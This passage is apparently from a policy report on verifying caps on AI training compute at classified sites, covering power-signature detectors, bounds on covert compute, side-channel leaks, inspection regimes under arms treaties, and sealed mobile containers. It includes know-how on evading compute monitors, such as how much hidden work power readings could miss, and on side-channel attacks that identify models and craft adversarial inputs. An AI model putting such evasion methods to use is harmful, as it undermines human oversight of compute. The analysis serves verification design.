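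The operator in this test did not adapt to the detector. Less than half an hour of the false-alarm test involved a model writing answers, so the true rate of false alarms for that work could be as high as six an hour. Signatures also change over time. When Kimpson recorded one during a few minutes of a single day, the program flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

The recording has to include every permitted activity and no forbidden work. If it leaves out a permitted activity, the alarm sounds almost constantly whenever that activity runs, so the problem is obvious. If it includes forbidden work, the monitor can later miss the same work without any sign of failure. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recording, and later to run known training on the chips to check that the alarm still works.

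Each of these steps is hardest at a secret site. The inspector would read an intelligence agency's code, which can reveal the design of its model and what the agency uses it for. Scher and Thiergart, who proposed the method, say that in some futures this information could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Any new model or task would need another recording, and the Pentagon replaced most of its classified AI in about six months this year. The agency would also have to let a foreign inspector run a training job inside the compound.

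An agency could reduce the exposure by processing public text during the recording. This might work because Kimpson's program ignores the overall strength of the signal, but nobody has tested whether the signature would still match when the model read intercepted messages. Baker and colleagues suggest recording signatures on the verifier's own chips instead. That would suit an agency that runs a commercial model unchanged, if signatures carry over from one chip to another.

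A signature alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. In Kimpson's test, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time when the chip was doing computing unrelated to AI. A code-breaking job would probably trigger the alarm, and the agency would then have to explain the job or leave the alarm unexplained.

### How much work a power meter could miss

Classifiers are used to identify what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, first released in October 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked how much computing a chip could do without the work being detectable from its power readings.

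The answer depends on how much energy each operation takes, which varies widely. On an Nvidia A100, the chip generation before the H100, the researchers measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of the difference came from the number format, but the values being multiplied also changed the energy use by a factor of nearly two. The same meter reading could therefore come from very different numbers of operations.

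The researchers assumed that the verifier could confirm that the declared work had run, and in which number format. Three measurements from the chip then determine how much else it might have done:

- Declared work in the 16-bit format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation.
- The cheapest hidden work took about 0.51 picojoules per operation.
- The power the chip drew when it was not computing varied within a band of 41 watts.

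In the worst case, the declared work uses 42% of the chip's top speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 131 trillion. The verifier has to accept any power reading that the most power-hungry declared work could explain. If the chip is running the least power-hungry kind, about 143 watts are available for hidden work, and the 41-watt band raises that to 184 watts. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, 184 watts could power about 360 trillion hidden operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's top 16-bit speed.

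The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which the A100 processes twice as fast. The declared work leaves 58% of the chip's time free, which would be just enough for the hidden work. Spare energy would fall if the chip did less declared work, and spare time would fall if it did more.

The 1.16 is an upper limit, because the calculation uses the value of every quantity that most favours the cheat. The researchers also ran pairs of jobs that drew the same energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The hidden work amounted to at most 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

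Further checks and assumptions lower the limit. Each row in this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column applies the A100 results to a site with 10,000 H100s at the speed assumed earlier. It is only a rough guide, because the researchers have not extended their limit from one chip to a whole site.

| What the verifier adds | Most work that could be hidden, as a share of capacity | Time for that share of 10,000 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP |
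|---|---|---|
| A power reading and a check of the declared number format | 1.16 | 2.5 days |
| Re-running the declared work on trusted chips | 0.34 | 8.5 days |
| An assumption that hidden work costs at least as much energy as the language-model calculations the researchers measured | 0.071 | 41 days |
| An assumption that the chip was in use throughout, so it never drew as little power as a cold one | 0.059 | 49 days |

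With only the first check, the verifier learns little more than it would from counting the chips. The second check helps a great deal, but only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, because a chip's energy use per operation changes with its speed and voltage. No deployable method can read the clock speed of a chip that its owner controls. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1 even after re-running.

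The last two rows depend on what a cheat would do. The third row is the more doubtful, because it rests on two versions of one small piece of a language model. The researchers also calculate a limit for hidden work that has to use 16-bit numbers, because serious training usually does. That would lower the 1.16 to 0.66, or the 0.34 to 0.23. Assuming 16-bit numbers is risky for newer chips, since DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit numbers, though of a different type from those in the test.

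Several inputs are estimates:

- The researchers could not control the chip's clock speed, so they took the effect of voltage, a factor of about 1.5, from general physics. Someone who controlled the clock might hide more than 1.16.
- They assumed that the energy cost of an operation differs by 0.05 picojoules between the prover's chips and the verifier's. Three more A100s agreed to within 2% to 3%, but chips from another manufacturer might differ by 0.2 picojoules, which would raise the 0.34 to 0.54.
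- They took the 5% margin for meter error from Nvidia's documentation for much older chips. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter, and an outside meter would be less precise because it would include cooling and losses in the power supply.
- They used Nvidia's published top speeds. With the speeds they measured themselves, the 1.16 would be 0.91.

Under a 10^27 cap, a site with 10,000 H100s would need about seven years to reach the limit even if it could hide 1.16 times its capacity, so power readings would add little to a chip count there. Under a 10^24 cap, power readings would be too weak even if every assumption in the table held.

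### What a rival could learn from the same readings

A rival can infer things from Rahman and Tajdari's sensor readings, which they call privacy-preserving because the readings contain no weights, code or data. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded the power and temperature of an Nvidia A40, a data-centre chip, about seven times a second for two minutes while it ran one of eight published language models. Their classifier identified the right model family out of four 89% of the time on average. Within two of the families, it identified the model's internal layout every time. Other jobs running on the same chip barely reduced its accuracy.

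Chaudhuri and colleagues then built substitutes for two image-recognition models from the models' layouts, and used them to make altered pictures that fooled the originals about 93% of the time. An army that uses AI to find tanks in drone footage would not want a rival to be able to fool its model this way.

The classifier chose among a few small models that it already had recordings of. A rival observing an unfamiliar model might learn its rough size but not which model it was. This limit probably protects American agencies, which mostly use models with secret weights, better than it protects the PLA. DeepSeek and Qwen publish their weights, so a rival could record the signature of every likely candidate in advance.

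When the researchers told Nvidia about the leak, the company advised switching off sensor readings for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. A site that followed this advice could not supply the readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs.

Traffic between chips reveals more about training. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to diagnose faults on a large training platform whose customers kept the details of their jobs private. The researchers used network switch records that list each transfer's start time, source, destination and size, but not its contents. One minute of these records was enough to identify every training job and how it was divided among the chips. The researchers also reconstructed the timing of the training steps to within 0.3%.

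That is strong evidence that a verifier could find large training runs from traffic, at least when nobody is hiding them, but Jiang and colleagues did not test an operator who was trying to hide one. A rival with the same records would know how many chips each classified job used, when it started and when it slowed down. The network recorder described earlier avoids revealing this by sending out commitments instead of the traffic records.

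Power readings could also show what a site's models were doing. When Kimpson's program had recordings only of models writing answers, it classified reading prompts as unfamiliar work, so the two activities look different in power readings. A rival might notice that an agency's models had begun to read far more than usual, perhaps because the agency was intercepting more messages.

The content itself is much harder to recover. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that extracted model weights and private inputs from physical measurements, mostly of small or specialised processors. There is no published case of anyone doing this through a meter on a data centre's power supply.

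### Slower, later and fewer readings

The parties could reduce the leak of information by making the power and network readings less detailed. How much this weakens verification depends on whether the verifier is trying to identify training or measure the total amount of work.

To identify training from a building's power supply, Kimpson and colleagues needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell from nearly 100% to 33%. At one every two seconds, the detector did no better than chance. Hourly averages would be useless for detecting training this way. Chaudhuri and colleagues took seven readings a second to identify models, and there are no published tests of what slower readings would reveal.

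Monthly energy totals would limit the total amount of hidden work about as well as detailed power readings, because the calculation behind the 1.16 uses only the total energy over a period. They would conceal which model was running and how busy the agency was on any given day, but a surge that lasted several weeks would still be visible. Like monthly reports of chip-hours, these totals would be frequent enough for a 10^27 cap but far too infrequent for a 10^24 cap.

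Measuring at the building instead of at each chip should also make individual models harder to recognise if the site runs many of them, because the readings from thousands of chips would blend together. If every analyst used the same model, blending would hide much less.

Delaying the readings would hide the timing of a surge, but a rival could still study old readings to work out what kind of model the agency had used.

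Keeping the detailed readings on site in a sealed box, like the information barrier for warheads, might work better. The agency would insist on examining the box's software, which is a problem for classifiers like Rahman and Tajdari's, because the evader who had studied their classifier was the hardest to catch. The building-level detector would suit the box better. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the operator knew exactly how it worked, and it still caught 87% of the best-hidden runs within a day, though only in simulation.

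## Inspecting classified sites

Someone has to go into a classified data centre to fit seals and meters, and to check later that nobody has tampered with them. If an agency refused to admit the agreement's ordinary inspectors, the parties could set up separate inspections with their own rules about who goes in, what they see and who reads the report. Inspectors have visited secret sites on negotiated terms under arms control treaties for decades.

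### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects a violation in another member state can request a challenge inspection there. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the inspection can be of any facility, declared or not. The host cannot refuse the visit, but it can limit what the inspectors see.

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the host to allow "the greatest degree of access" it can. The host may take steps to protect national security, but not to hide a violation. It can remove papers from offices, cover equipment with shrouds, log off computers and limit chemical tests to showing whether a banned substance is present. It can also have inspectors choose a set number of buildings or rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In exceptional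 cases, it can admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. If it withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the thing does not violate the convention, perhaps by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

The host state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspection team lands. If it objects to the accusing state's boundary around the site, it can propose a different one that encloses all of the original. The two sides can negotiate for up to 24 hours at the airport and 72 hours at the site, after which the host's boundary applies. The host must let the team inside within 108 hours of landing. The inspection can last 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

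That timetable would be too slow to enforce a low training cap. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 108 hours, so a site could finish a forbidden run while diplomats were still negotiating the inspection perimeter. Chemical weapons leave traces in soil and drains, but technicians can restore the original network cabling in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to rely on broken seals as evidence.

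The convention's exit checks would not work well either, because inspectors may examine goods vehicles leaving the site but not people or their private cars. That limit makes sense for drums of nerve agent, but an engineer could carry a finished model out on a drive in a pocket.

### A right that nobody has used

Although some states have suspected violations, none had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Greengarden (2020) argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the US-led coalition should have requested one after the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people, instead of bombing Syria. Governments have preferred to send the OPCW on improvised missions, including to Syria, Ukraine and Britain.

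A state that requests an inspection has to set out the information behind its suspicion, which probably deters some requests. Harack and colleagues describe the general problem that a state revealing what its spies have found may also reveal how they found it. A state that accuses a rival and finds nothing is also embarrassed, and can expect a request in return.

Disuse has also left many countries unprepared for challenge inspections. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not named the airports where inspectors could land, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use. If a chip agreement relied on challenge inspections, its members might not be ready when one was needed. Routine visits with a yearly quota avoid both problems, since they imply no accusation and give everyone practice.

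### American and Russian inspectors under New START

New START let each side inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and eight at places with only non-deployed weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted 35 Russian sites, so Americans could inspect each one about every two years on average.

Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged lists giving the number of warheads on each missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, visiting inspectors could then choose one missile to check at short notice. The hosts opened the missile's nose with the warheads covered, and the inspectors counted the covered objects, so they learned the number of warheads without seeing their design. If the hosts said that one of the objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could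 test it with a neutron detector.

The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* covers tools in great detail. Inspectors brought tape measures, torches and up to 100 tamper-proof seals. The hosts could impound any item they thought might be used for something unconnected with the inspection. The hosts also supplied the camera and the satellite receivers used to confirm a missile silo's position. When inspectors wanted a photograph, they agreed on the angle with their escort, who took and printed the picture. Every missile carried a permanent identifier, which the inspectors could read and compare with the list.

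Russia and the United States had carried out 328 inspections when both governments paused the visits in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to American inspectors, complaining that Western sanctions kept its own teams from travelling. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later without another visit. The dispute that ended the inspections had little to do with the inspectors' conduct.

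### A visit to a classified data centre

Suppose an intelligence agency has declared 9,984 H100s at one site, in 1,248 servers of eight chips each. The servers are grouped into 156 sealed pods of 64 chips, and each pod has one slow cable leading out. The agency has given the verifier every chip's serial number and a plan showing where each pod stands.

Ten inspectors land in the host country and name the site a few hours later. The host then has a day to bring them there. Site staff use the time to switch off screens, clear noticeboards and cover the labels that show which programme uses which pod. They also cover the cabinets that hold disks, encryption machines and other equipment without AI chips.

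The inspectors first count the servers and compare the total with the plan. They then make the spot check described earlier, choosing 60 serial numbers at random and asking to see those chips. To show a chip's label, technicians have to shut down its server and pull it out. If each chip takes half an hour, two groups of inspectors need 15 hours. The checks would also interrupt about 50 of the 156 pods in turn, so the agency has good reason to want few visits.

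Inspectors then walk around each pod, confirm that only the permitted cable leaves it, and compare the seal's number and scratches with a photograph from the last visit. At ten minutes a pod, this takes two groups another 13 hours. Inspectors working in shifts could finish everything in two days, well within the 84 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

The shrouded cabinets are the weak point because they could hide undeclared chips. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a meter on the cabinet's power supply would detect it if it were running, but not if the host had turned it off. The inspectors would do better to choose one shrouded cabinet in ten and look through a gap in the cover, as the chemical weapons inspection rules allow.

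The inspectors leave with a tally sheet, the list of 60 serial numbers and printed photographs of the seals, all signed by both sides. Anything with a memory chip stays in the building. Until better equipment exists, simple visits like this could provide much of the verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for immature technology, and that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

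Harack and colleagues think a person walking through a data centre is very unlikely to sense anything highly secret, since they would see only the layout, equipment and connections that the visit is meant to check. That seems right for most secrets. But loud fans and hot air show whether the chips are busy that day, so an agency preparing for a crisis would want to run dummy work during the visit.

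Unless the pods are small enough to meet the cap, the verifier also needs some evidence of what the chips have computed, and visits of this kind don't provide it.

### Choosing the inspectors

Few inspectors suit both sides, because the host wants people who would never give its rival unauthorized information, and the rival wants people it already trusts.

| Inspectors | What could leak | Whom they would convince |
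|---|---|---|
| Officials of the rival state | Anything they notice, directly to the rival's intelligence services | The rival, but few other governments |
| Staff of an international body | Reports stored on the body's computers, and whatever former staff remember | Most governments, and the rival if it trusts the staff |
| Nationals of a third state, cleared by the host | Less, but their own government may learn some of it | The rival only if it thinks the third state is independent |

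Under New START, each side's officials inspected the other's sites, but the Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from challenge inspection teams. The accusing state may send an observer, who can make recommendations and report to its embassy but sees only as much of the site as the host allows.

An international body is a target for spies. In 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Members can also easily leave such a body short of money. The OPCW is missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States has not paid its share, and may have to pause destroying munitions in Syria (Deutsch 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). It is also difficult to keep experienced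 staff. The OPCW normally limits its inspectors to seven years, and in 2024 its members had to let it rehire former ones.

Clearing inspectors from a third state would be a difficult compromise. The United States would readily clear British or Australian citizens because it already shares secrets with their governments, but China would regard them as effectively American. A government that both sides considered independent would have little experience guarding American or Chinese secrets, and both sides would try to recruit its inspectors as spies.

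The rival's own officials would probably be the best inspectors for a visit like the one above. They see little if the host prepares properly, and their government will believe them. An international body makes more sense for handling sensitive records, where a leak would matter more.

### Keeping the chips away from other secrets

A host can reduce what inspectors learn by moving the chips. Harack and colleagues advise states not to put AI hardware beside other sensitive equipment, such as advanced weapons. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, an intelligence compound could not be inspected because of what surrounded the chips. A separate hall would be more like the commercial site, where a deal was possible.

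The chemical convention's boundary rules show what "by itself" might mean. The boundary must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If a server hall shares a wall with an operations room, no legal boundary can include one without the other. A hall with its own entrance, fence and power line, 20 metres or more from its neighbours, could be inspected alone.

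This is cheap to arrange before construction but expensive afterwards. Amazon's planned government regions and the buildings in the $9 billion request could follow such a rule from the start. Venado and El Capitan are already inside nuclear weapons laboratories, so inspectors would have to travel through them in vehicles with covered windows.

Separation also has a military disadvantage, because a hall that holds only AI chips, at an address the rival knows, is a convenient target, and so is the cable that links it to the analysts. An agency would want some of its computing elsewhere during a war.

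### Containers that move after inspection

Harack and colleagues suggest inspecting a small data centre inside a shipping container and then letting the host move it to a place the rival doesn't know. They call the idea highly speculative, but it addresses the armed forces' most serious objection to declaring where their chips are.

The container would go to a building that both states had checked and guarded together. Engineers from both sides would examine the hardware there at the same time, because if they took turns in their own workshops, the side that had it last could alter it. They would then close the container, switch on its tamper sensors and return it to the host, who could drive it to a forest or an underground garage.

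A 12-metre container holds about 100 H100-equivalents, so 10,000 chips would need 100 containers. One container alone would take about nine and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP, while all 100 wired together could do it in three days. Monitoring after the move would mainly serve to show that the containers had stayed closed and apart.

| What the verifier would monitor | What it would show | What it could give away |
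|---|---|---|
| Tamper sensors in the shell | Nobody has opened the container | Its location, from the timing of shocks |
| Signed messages at regular intervals | The same container is still sealed and working | Its distance, from the time a reply takes |
| The volume of data going in and out | It is not sharing a large training run | How busy the unit is |
| Cryptographic commitments to its work | The host can later prove what ran | Very little, unless the host has to hand over the records |

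A container's replies and sensor readings could reveal its location. A rival could estimate its distance by timing its replies, as the Chip Security Act would allow for exported chips. The host could prevent this by sending everything through its own network and releasing replies on a fixed schedule. Harack and colleagues also worry that a rival might set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and look for it in the sensor readings. A natural earthquake would also work. Seismic waves travel through the Earth's crust at about 6 kilometres a second, so a few shocks, each timed to the nearest second, could locate a container to within several kilometres. Readings with times rounded to the nearest hour would be too imprecise for this but would still show that someone had forced the door.

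If a container stopped transmitting for longer than an agreed time, the host would have to bring it back for inspection. An army would find that hard to accept, since units stop transmitting in wartime to avoid being found. The rule could instead depend on how many containers had stopped transmitting at once. In a week, one container could do only a small fraction of the computation allowed under a 10^24 cap, but 100 could do twice the allowed amount.

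The verifier could also recall containers at random. If the host had altered 10 of the 100, recalling 20 a year would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. The rival's satellites could follow the lorry returning each recalled container to its site, so the host would need to send the containers back through tunnels or busy ports. Repairs raise the same difficulty, because a technician who opened a container to replace a chip would set off the alarm. Harack and colleagues suggest installing spare capacity and tolerating some failures.

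They also describe a bargain suited to these containers, in which the parties would allow only inference in the hidden containers and keep all large-scale development in big data centres with known addresses. A state that abandoned the agreement would put its development sites at risk of attack, while the models its forces already used would probably survive. Neither side would then gain much by striking first. The hardest part is that the bargain depends on telling inference from training inside a sealed container that no inspector can visit.

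### Relying on each side's own intelligence

The parties could also skip inspections and have each government monitor the others by its own means. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* says that the United States and Russia collect most of the information they need with their own satellites and other technical means, and use data exchanges and visits to confirm it. Harack and colleagues note that every agreement limiting nuclear weapons before 1987 relied entirely on each side's own technical means.

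Intelligence collection needs no permission and gives the host country no chance to hide evidence first. But satellite photographs show how big a data centre is, not what it computes. Spies and hackers can sometimes find that out, though Harack and colleagues doubt that they could do it reliably or that both sides would do it equally well. A government that lost its best source would have no warning that it no longer knew what the other side was computing.

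According to the Congressional Research Service, Washington has called past treaties verifiable if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. If a violator used 10,000 H100s, intelligence services would have years to notice a violation of a 10^27 cap, but only three days under a 10^24 cap.

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić, 2025) examines checks that need nobody on site. Under the 1991 START treaty, for example, a host had to open the roofs of its mobile missile garages on request so that the other side's satellites could count the launchers. Similarly, a data centre could switch off its declared chips at a time chosen by the rival while a satellite measured the heat, and the host would have to explain anything that stayed warm. An agency would agree to this only if it could refuse during a crisis, and a refusal would itself give the rival information.

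### A two-party channel and the states outside it

The United States and China might keep their classified sites out of a wider agreement and check each other under a private one. Each would give its list of classified chips only to the other. They would exchange a fixed number of visits and settle disputes in a joint commission, as the United States and Russia did under New START. The wider agreement would still cover commercial sites everywhere.

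The rivals Argentina and Brazil have run something similar inside a global system. Since 1991 each country's inspectors have checked the other's nuclear sites, with the IAEA working alongside them. This was easier because neither country has nuclear weapons to hide.

A bilateral arrangement would appeal to the two governments because fewer people would see the reports. The United States might accept China knowing the size of its classified pool and still not want Russia or Iran to know. The rules could also be written for the two countries' particular chips and buildings, which would be difficult in an agreement with a hundred signatories.

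Other states would have good reasons to object. International inspectors might have access to their military chips but not to those of the United States and China, which hold the two largest pools. West Germany and Japan made a similar complaint about nuclear safeguards in the 1960s. Other states would also have to trust the two governments' assurances that both were obeying the cap. If both wanted to train larger military models, they could secretly agree to ignore each other's violations, and no other state would be able to tell.

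The agreement would also have to settle how to count allies' classified computing. The Top Secret cloud that Amazon is building for Australia, for example, could count towards the American quota, an Australian one or neither. China would insist on the American quota, because otherwise the United States could put chips in friendly countries to get around its quota. Inspectors would then examine Australia's intelligence computing under a treaty Australia had not signed.

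The fate of New START is the strongest argument for involving outsiders. When relations between two governments collapse, a two-party channel collapses too, and other states lose whatever assurance it gave them.

The two states could reduce some of these drawbacks by publishing their totals, as the United States did with both sides' New START figures. They could open the channel to any country whose classified pool passed an agreed size, which would bring in Russia or India before their pools became a reason for the first two to leave. They could also deposit a cryptographic commitment to each inspection report with an international body. Outsiders could not read the reports, but if a dispute later forced the governments to release them, anyone could check that neither had altered its copy. The commitment would not expose a false report that both governments had agreed on.
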